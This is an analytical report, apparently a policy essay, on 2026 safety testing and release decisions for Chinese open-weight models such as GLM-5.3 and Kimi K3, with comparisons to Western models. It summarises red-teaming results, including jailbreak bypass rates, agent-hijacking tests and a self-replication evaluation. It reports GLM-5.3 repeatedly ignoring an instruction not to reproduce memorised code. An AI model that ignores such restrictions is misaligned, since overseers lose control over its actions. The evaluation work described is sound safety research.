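UK AISI and CAISI had to test Kimi K3 on Moonshot's hosted version, and the way it was hosted meant they ran only a selection of their cyber tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They estimated its overall cyber ability from one benchmark with 41 tasks, whereas they had tested the other models on a wider range. UK AISI planned to run its standard tests once the weights were public, which was too late to inform the release. Moonshot could have avoided this by giving the testers the weights in confidence before release.

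The assessment found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed American models at cyberattacks, which was a reason to release it. But its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting them, so Moonshot also had a reason to wait. Moonshot could have argued that stronger refusals would make little difference because users can remove them with further training. Or it could have postponed the release, trained Kimi K3 to refuse more requests for cyberattacks and asked the agencies to test it again.

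Moonshot doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the assessment. The agencies' document, updated on August 12, includes no reply from the company, and neither does TechInformed's account, written after the weights came out. The assessment evidently didn't delay the release. It may have influenced Moonshot's preparations in ways the company hasn't described, but four days was little time to retrain and retest a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

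More encouragingly, Moonshot later deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing its weights in November. For an open model, this is a better response than adding refusals, because the model remains less capable even if a user removes its refusals. Moonshot may have been responding late to the July assessment, but it could equally have been responding to the argument over GLM-5.3 in August or to officials in Beijing, who had begun to discuss limits on open releases.

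### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. It explained that the model's cyber abilities had grown faster than it expected.

GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 most in writing attacks, according to Z.ai's own scores. The CyberGym score, for finding flaws, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, while the ExploitBench score more than doubled, from 24.4% to 54.4%. The number of attacks completed in ExploitGym's six-hour test more than tripled, from 39 to 130. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a restricted closed model, was still far ahead, with 78.0% on ExploitBench and 247 attacks in ExploitGym, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

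The size of GLM-5.3's cybersecurity gains surprised Z.ai more than the fact that the model improved. Axios reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model became better at writing exploits because the training rewarded it for exploiting flaws. A developer that rewards this kind of work should expect to need a cyber assessment before release, even if it can't predict the score.

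Z.ai also had an earlier warning, since CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop the model from helping to develop exploits.

### The protections Z.ai added

Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These protections were meant to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity or running authorised tests. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

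Of these measures, only the training affects the downloaded weights. The trusted access programme could restrict what people do with a downloaded copy only if Z.ai had removed the sensitive abilities from the public version, which it hasn't said it did. Most of the announced protections therefore applied to Z.ai's own service.

The two weeks still gave defenders a head start, because Z.ai let selected security partners use the model first in controlled environments. It isn't clear how exclusive that access was. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published while the weights were still pending, lists subscription and Z.ai API prices for the model, so paying customers seem to have had access before the public could download it, but through a service that Z.ai could monitor.

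Some coverage makes the outside testing sound more relevant to safety than it was. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes "intensive red-teaming trials" with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The partners used the model to look for bugs in other people's software and found 2,436 in 269 projects. That shows how useful GLM-5.3 is to a defender, and indirectly to an attacker, but not whether it refuses a criminal's request or how it behaves after tampering. Z.ai announced the bug count at the launch, so these trials came before the two-week review.

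### When the weights came out

Sources disagree about whether Z.ai released the weights on August 25 or August 28. The evidence favours August 28, exactly two weeks after the announcement.

The earlier date, August 25, comes from *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, which states that the weights arrived three days early. noze checked Hugging Face on September 2 and didn't see the release itself. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on August 29, in *GLM-5.3*, that Z.ai had announced the release the night before. The German site KIberblick also gives August 28, in *GLM-5.3*, and notes that the software company Unsloth began offering compressed versions that day. Z.ai may have created the page on August 25 and opened it to the public three days later, which would explain the disagreement.

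Z.ai finished its review on the day it had promised. The company may have been willing to miss that date, but outsiders can't tell from an on-time review whether the findings could have changed it. OpenAI's delay was stronger evidence that testing could affect the schedule, because Altman didn't say when the delay would end.

### What Z.ai disclosed afterwards

Z.ai doesn't appear to have published any results from its two-week review. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai manager quoted by IT之家, described the review as a comprehensive safety evaluation that the company added because of the model's cyber abilities. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports those abilities but not the review. KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, though it gives Z.ai credit for delaying at all.

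Independent assessments came later. CAISI published one on September 17, 20 days after the weights were released. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Tests by the security company Irregular followed in late October, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

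Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells competing models and restricts its own strongest cyber model, so their conclusion suits their employer. If their figures are roughly right, GLM-5.3 had little protection even against unskilled misuse after the extra training. But nobody has published a similar test of the August 14 version, so the safeguards may have been weak even after improving. Z.ai could show whether they improved by releasing its refusal rates from before and after the review.

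Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later worked with Z.ai on their joint framework, told Reuters that the delay was, "to the best of my knowledge", the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. That is consistent with the other cases here, including Moonshot, which had held back its weights a month earlier but attributed the wait to technical work with partners. Wagner also said that Chinese practices for managing the risks of open weights were becoming more sophisticated, but this is harder to assess without results from the review.

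### A security review for the largest hosts

Z.ai also changed its licence from the standard MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to one for GLM-5.3 that is nearly the same but adds a condition for companies that host the model for others. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

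According to noze, the condition applies to companies that give customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. It exempts products that use GLM-5.3 for a specific feature, and services that only pass requests to a model someone else hosts. A large cloud provider offering GLM-5.3 through an API would therefore need the review, but a company that built it into an accounting program would not.

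The idea behind the clause is sensible, because reviewing hosting companies could restore some of the control that a developer gives up by releasing the weights. GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed and 217 gigabytes in its most compressed version, which loses a lot of quality. Both versions are too large for most people's computers, so most people will use the model through a hosting company, where filters and account bans can still work.

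But the threshold is in the wrong place for this purpose. The clause covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, and exempts small hosts, even those with no monitoring. It also doesn't affect a criminal who downloads the model. The clause may have a commercial purpose too, since it gives Z.ai a say over the companies best able to compete with its own hosting business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a more openly commercial version, which requires qualifying hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

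The clause doesn't cover the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash either. Z.ai published its weights on August 27 under the plain MIT licence, and by September 2 people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the main model. Flash may well be less dangerous, but Z.ai's public statements about the review concern the larger model. Z.ai should explain why the safety measure leaves out the more popular version.

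### Meta's change of policy

Meta changed its policy on open weights more gradually. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would be safer than the alternatives because many people could examine them. In a public letter on July 30, 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

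On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg gave two reasons besides safety. He said some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors. He also said Meta's thinking hadn't changed much, since it had never published everything it built. He linked the safety concerns mainly to future systems.

Since then, Meta has kept its strongest models closed, most recently Muse Wonder. It now earns money by selling access to them, which is enough to explain why it doesn't release their weights. The evidence that safety decided the matter would be stronger if tests showed that Muse Wonder crossed a threshold in Meta's framework and Muse Spark Open did not.

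Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training before publishing it. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a developer changing a model's weights because it planned to publish them.

Whatever Meta's motives, its approach has a safety benefit. Meta had about six months to see how people used and misused the closed Muse Spark before publishing a version of it. Moonshot had 11 days with Kimi K3 and Z.ai had 14 with GLM-5.3, and both published their flagship models. OpenAI also kept stronger models closed when it released gpt-oss. A mistake in safety testing will probably do more harm in a flagship than in a weaker model, even if all four companies are equally likely to make one.

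### The White House review

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit frontier models for review 30 days before release. This waiting period doesn't apply to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

Officials showed companies the detailed framework on August 4, ten days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their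 release.

The White House decided not to publish the framework, so these details depend on unnamed sources. Fortune (2026) gives a similar account and notes that the exclusion covers the models that most worry US officials, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It also covers American open models from companies such as Meta and NVIDIA. Fortune found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

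The exclusion is backwards from a safety standpoint, because a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. A 30-day review would also have lasted longer than the wait for either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. However, the review is voluntary, so Chinese companies would have little reason to give American officials their unreleased models. The change would probably affect American open-weight developers most and could put them at a disadvantage.

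Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

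## What independent tests found

Most independent safety results for Chinese open models come from tests run after the weights were public. One of the fullest is CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI finished it on July 8, 2026 and published it on July 17, a month after Z.ai released the model. GLM-5.2 usually refused requests that stated a criminal purpose, but it never refused to write exploits when the task mentioned no crime. The nonprofit SaferAI tested the same model and saw no refusals.

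### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It used a version that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, which seems to be what Z.ai serves its customers, and followed the company's recommended settings. To check its setup, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores.

For the cyber refusal test, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests about planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading security tools. Much of this work is useful to both attackers and defenders, so each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. A grading model judged that GLM-5.2 did not fully comply with most of the requests. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, which still refused most requests under the most effective one.

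A jailbreak can get a model to start answering without producing anything useful. CAISI therefore also counted how many of the relevant keywords each answer contained. The best jailbreak tended to lower that number.

GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently when CAISI gave it tasks to carry out. It never refused on ten tasks from ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, where it had up to 300 turns per task to build an exploit. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks at random would still get through ten without a refusal about 6% of the time. But UK AISI also saw few refusals when it gave open models cyber tasks, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

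In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, which were all closed, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A wrong answer about growing a pathogen would count against GLM-5.2 as much as a correct one, so the result is weak evidence of how much the model could actually help a user.

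The model's best result was its resistance to agent hijacking, but the evidence that it resists hijacking better than other open models is narrow. The test using public attacks covered four malicious tasks. The harder test, which used attacks tailored to each model, covered only one task and one way of delivering the attack.

### Why SaferAI found no refusals

CAISI's and SaferAI's findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse stated criminal purposes but not the techniques a criminal would use. The Next Web describes SaferAI's tasks as offensive cyber work and dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful applications), and such tasks needn't mention a crime. A model has an obvious reason to refuse to help someone break into a hospital, but a request to exploit a known flaw in a test program looks like a security exercise.

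An attacker can leave the purpose out of a request, so refusals like GLM-5.2's in the 30-request test would stop careless or naive users more often than competent ones.

Wording explains the biology results less completely. GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's sensitive questions even when they didn't mention a crime, but it refused none of SaferAI's. SaferAI may have asked milder questions, such as why a laboratory procedure had failed, but outsiders can't tell without seeing both sets.

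Filters on Z.ai's own service can't easily explain why SaferAI saw fewer refusals than CAISI, because filters add refusals. CAISI tested the bare weights and still saw many refusals. If SaferAI used Z.ai's API, it should have seen at least as many on the same questions. If SaferAI ran the weights itself, neither group's results were affected by a hosted filter. How the testers accessed the model could explain the difference only indirectly, for example if a hosting company changed the model's standing instructions or turned off its reasoning.

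The access route probably had more effect on Claude Opus 4.7, the closed model that refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test. Some of those refusals may have come from Anthropic's classifiers rather than the model itself.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own filtered service with the official Kimi K3 weights running on another company's servers without a filter. The effect of access is hard to isolate in this test because the model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service. Any difference between the two setups could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host.

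A clearer experiment would use one set of tasks, each written with and without a criminal purpose, and run both versions through the developer's API and on the bare weights, with all other settings the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, similarly recommends reporting access conditions separately from a model's behaviour. It doesn't treat openness as evidence that a model is inherently weak or that its developer underinvested in safety.

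### DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks in CAISI's report ten months later suggests that Z.ai had done better than DeepSeek, although the two sets of results may not be directly comparable.

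CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4, alongside GLM-5.2. The larger version, V4-Pro, was about as good as GLM-5.2 at software work. It scored 43.8% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 41.7% for GLM-5.2. On a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score at 32%, compared with 39.3% for GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions and withstood tailored hijacking attempts for longer.

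The comparison between the DeepSeek and Z.ai models is one of the fairer ones in the assessment, because both ran as bare weights on the same agency's servers. The two developers work under the same Chinese rules and publish similarly little safety documentation for these models, yet the models' safeguards differed. Treating "Chinese open models" as a single safety category would obscure that difference.

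Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 and apparently no more reluctant to attack. UK AISI and CAISI gave it the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI had used on earlier models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, all of them closed. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that the designers had planted.

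The testers used the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot hosted, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That reflects worse on Moonshot than the same result from the weights alone would, because a company can add filters to its own service. However, the American companies' filters were switched off for the same comparison, and Moonshot may have switched its filters off too.

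To place models on a single scale, the two agencies use a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. In the version that CAISI describes, each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI stretches this scale in its charts so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points lower has about a 9% chance.

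The method assumes that a single underlying ability explains success on every task, which is a reasonable simplification for a model with results from many tests. But Kimi K3's rating came from ExploitBench alone, so the rating would be misleading if the model were unusually good or bad at attacking browsers.

### GLM-5.3 and the effect of test settings

Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its September assessment. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on October 30 with a test that nearly produced the opposite conclusion.

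Four weeks earlier, the Japanese institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench, where it scored 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks.

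The institute changed three settings that control how the testing software handles a model's reasoning, including whether it feeds earlier reasoning back to the model at the next turn. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's rose to 3.37. The testers couldn't say how much each change contributed.

If the institute had published the first result, readers would have seen a government test suggesting that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless as an exploit writer. Any report that a model can't do something dangerous could mislead readers in the same way, and the risk is greater for open models because attackers can choose their own tools and settings. The institute warns that a model's failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

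The table compares ExploitBench scores from government testers, converted to percentages where necessary.

| Model | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | – | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | About 61% | – | 52.1% |

CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each task and kept the best, whereas the Japanese testers generally allowed one. This difference may explain much of the gap between their scores. Z.ai reported a score between the two, 54.4%. Three organisations with different interests therefore agree fairly well on how capable the model is. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 may be weaker evidence, because they are so close to the joint British and American results that Z.ai may have copied from them.

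Japan's results also place GLM-5.3 above Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, but this ranking is less certain. Both GLM models were tested with the corrected settings, while the institute reused the 5.22-point score it had published for Opus 4.8 earlier in October. If the Japanese testers used the ordinary public service, Anthropic's filters may also have blocked some attempts.

GLM-5.3 reached the most severe outcome category on eight tasks, and seven of those exploits could run whatever code the attacker chose. Opus 4.8 reached that category once and GLM-5.2 never did. The exploits targeted a standalone JavaScript engine, without the other protections of a full browser. The flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them or even working exploits.

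The full run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task. 日本時事新聞 also mentions reports of attackers running an open-weight model in a cloud account they had hijacked. An attacker who does that doesn't pay for the hardware, which weakens the argument that large models are out of reach for most criminals.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's released weights on longer attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of 13 scenarios based on real incidents and completed three of them at least once, which Irregular called its strongest result for an open model. In those three, GLM-5.3 used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, then coordinated its work across several machines. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had done best on narrower exercises. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2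 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved three that required several linked exploitation steps and a change of approach after an early failure.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had memorised parts of the open-source code used in another test, in which it had to find flaws planted by the testers. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. This broke no rule, but it means the model didn't always find the flaws by analysis. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same.

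In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did. This matters even to businesses with no interest in hacking, because an agent that ignores a restriction in order to get the right answer may also ignore one on which files it can change. Pogorelec gives no rate for other models on this test, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 is more likely than its rivals to ignore such instructions.

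### Bare weights against filtered services

Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This uneven comparison is the main flaw in the evidence on refusals, because Claude is a closed model and Anthropic can put extra filters around it.

| Evaluation | Chinese model | Models compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
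| CAISI on GLM-5.2, refusals and hijacking | Bare weights | Closed American models with the filters that the public gets |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, capabilities | Bare weights | Closed American models with the outer filters off |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, cyber | Moonshot's hosted version | Closed American models with the outer filters off |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | Access route not reported by The Next Web | Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) |
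| Fasano and colleagues on GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 with its own safeguards | Claude (closed) with safeguards on |

Filters can greatly distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each refuse 70 out of 100 harmful requests, but one has a classifier that blocks 80% of the harmful requests the model fails to refuse. The unfiltered model will answer 30 requests and the filtered one only six. A tester would report that the unfiltered model was five times as likely to answer a harmful request, even though both developers had trained their models to refuse equally well.

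CAISI's setup is defensible for some purposes. CAISI says it tested the Chinese models as they would run if someone hosted them without extra protection, and the American ones as the public gets them. A criminal choosing between a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 and a Claude subscription faces that difference, so a policymaker who wants to know which product is easier to misuse can use the results as they stand.

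The results are much weaker evidence about whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than OpenAI or Anthropic did. CAISI could have looked into this with little extra work, because it already had versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with the outer filters disabled, which it used to measure capability. Sending the same 30 cyber requests and the biology questions to those versions would have separated the effect of the filters from the effect of the training.

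The capability tests are fairer because testers removed the outer filters from the American models. But they left in place the refusals trained into each model, which may have lowered the scores of models that refuse more. Claude Opus 4.8 could in principle have lost points on ExploitBench by declining some of the work, while GLM-5.2 declined none of the ten tasks CAISI checked for refusals.

### Western open models in the same tests

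A fair test of Chinese practice would run Chinese and Western open-weight models on the same hardware with the same prompts. Neither CAISI's refusal tests of GLM-5.2 nor the joint assessment of Kimi K3 compares the Chinese model with a Western open-weight one. Agarwal's comparison group also lacks one, containing only two closed American models and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The clearest direct comparison is CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model. It includes OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it measures only capabilities. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of tasks each model solved.

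| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |

On the two hacking tests combined, gpt-oss did about as well as Kimi K2 Thinking and better than both DeepSeek models. It was weaker than all three Chinese models at fixing software and at science. OpenAI's safety documents were unusually thorough, but its model was not less capable at hacking. OpenAI had measured that ability before release and described it to the public.

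OpenAI's worst-case study also allows an indirect comparison of refusals. The released gpt-oss refused every written question about creating a biological threat. The three Chinese models, which Wallace and colleagues had not altered, scored about as well as the retrained gpt-oss, so they must have answered many of the questions.

That is the best available sign that a Western open model had stronger biology refusals than its Chinese contemporaries. But it comes from OpenAI, which had a release to justify and designed the comparison to measure danger rather than refusals. The comparison also dates from the summer of 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since, at least for Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested in 2026.

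The same study shows no sign of a gap in cyber refusals. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking challenges, just as GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits for CAISI. Critics who blame Z.ai for this should hold OpenAI's open model to the same standard, although GLM-5.2's compliance is more dangerous because the model is far more capable.

The Beam report also compares Western and Chinese open models on biology, but Beam's developer was making the case for its own model. None of these refusal comparisons covers Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, a Mistral model, or Muse Spark Open, which is the closest Western counterpart to GLM-5.3 in size and date.

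CAISI could fill much of this gap quickly because it already has 30 cyber requests, a set of biology questions and a hijacking test that it can run on downloaded weights. Running them on Muse Spark Open, the latest Gemma and a current Mistral model would show whether GLM-5.2 refused unusually few requests for an open model or only fewer than a filtered service does.

### Results that favour Chinese models

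The best-known result in favour of a Chinese model is still an older jailbreak test by Holistic AI. MiniMax M2 did as well in it as Claude 4.5, a closed model, and far better than Moonshot's Kimi K2. Holistic AI sells governance software and has no obvious reason to favour MiniMax.

Closed Western models can also do badly. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. Closed American models as a group are therefore a poor benchmark for good safeguards, because the result depends heavily on which company's model a tester picks. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GLM-5.2 might have looked better against Grok 4.5.

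Chinese researchers have also compared models from both countries. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma et al., 2026) came from a project associated with Fudan University. Of the six models named in its full title, only Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has downloadable weights. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, an image generator, is Chinese but closed. The report is therefore useful for comparing individual products across borders, but like CAISI's work, it can't show whether Chinese open models are less safe than Western open ones.

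Shanghai AI Laboratory updated its tests of severe risks in February 2026. The new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a self-replication test in which the AI has limited resources, and reports how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, behaved on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The laboratory also proposed and tested ways to reduce the risks it found. Critics say this kind of research on loss of control is scarce in China, though this example comes from a state-supported laboratory, not from one of the companies with the most widely used models.

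### CAISI as a tester of foreign models

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls on the chips that Chinese developers need. The department could use CAISI's findings to justify keeping Chinese models out of American data centres. The department's leaders also have some control over what CAISI publishes, and they withheld its results for DeepSeek's R1 for months. A Chinese company has good reason to ask whether CAISI's tests are meant to inform customers or to support trade policy.

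Parts of CAISI's reports suggest an interest in competition as well as safety, since they give market details that don't help a user judge the risk of running the models. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives Z.ai's revenue and stock market value. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking reports that, a month after release, the model had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same stage.

CAISI also scores models on "CCP alignment", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. These results are useful to anyone who wants accurate answers about Chinese politics, and they show that political training remains in the downloaded weights. But they are unrelated to biological weapons or hacking, and a headline that combines censorship with these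 risks can make a censored model sound physically dangerous.

The agency has nevertheless published results that it would have left out if it were trying to discredit Chinese models. It reported that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 and that the model resisted jailbreaks moderately well. It warned that tests through Z.ai's own API might give different results. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which raised the scores by about five to ten percentage points.

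CAISI's capability scores are the most trustworthy part of its work, because ExploitBench is public and others have repeated the test. The Japanese institute's score for GLM-5.2 was within half a percentage point of CAISI's. Japan is an American ally, so this check isn't fully neutral, but Z.ai, which has no reason to help CAISI, scored GLM-5.3 only about seven points lower than CAISI did.

CAISI's refusal results need more caution because the questions are private, a model grades the answers, and nobody outside the agency can repeat the test. Keeping questions about weapons secret is sensible, since publishing them would let developers train on them and might give criminals ideas. But CAISI could share them in confidence with UK AISI and a Chinese evaluator such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, and let each publish its own scores for the same open weights.

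Shanghai AI Laboratory has a similar conflict of interest. It has government support and releases its own open models, so foreign readers could doubt a favourable report on Qwen or Kimi, much as Chinese readers doubt CAISI. The private testers have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Irregular sells security services, which are in greater demand when companies worry about AI attacks. Their most useful findings are those that an outsider with the weights can check, such as whether GLM-5.3 refuses a given task. Anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can repeat that test years from now, which may not be possible with a closed model because its owner can change it at any time.
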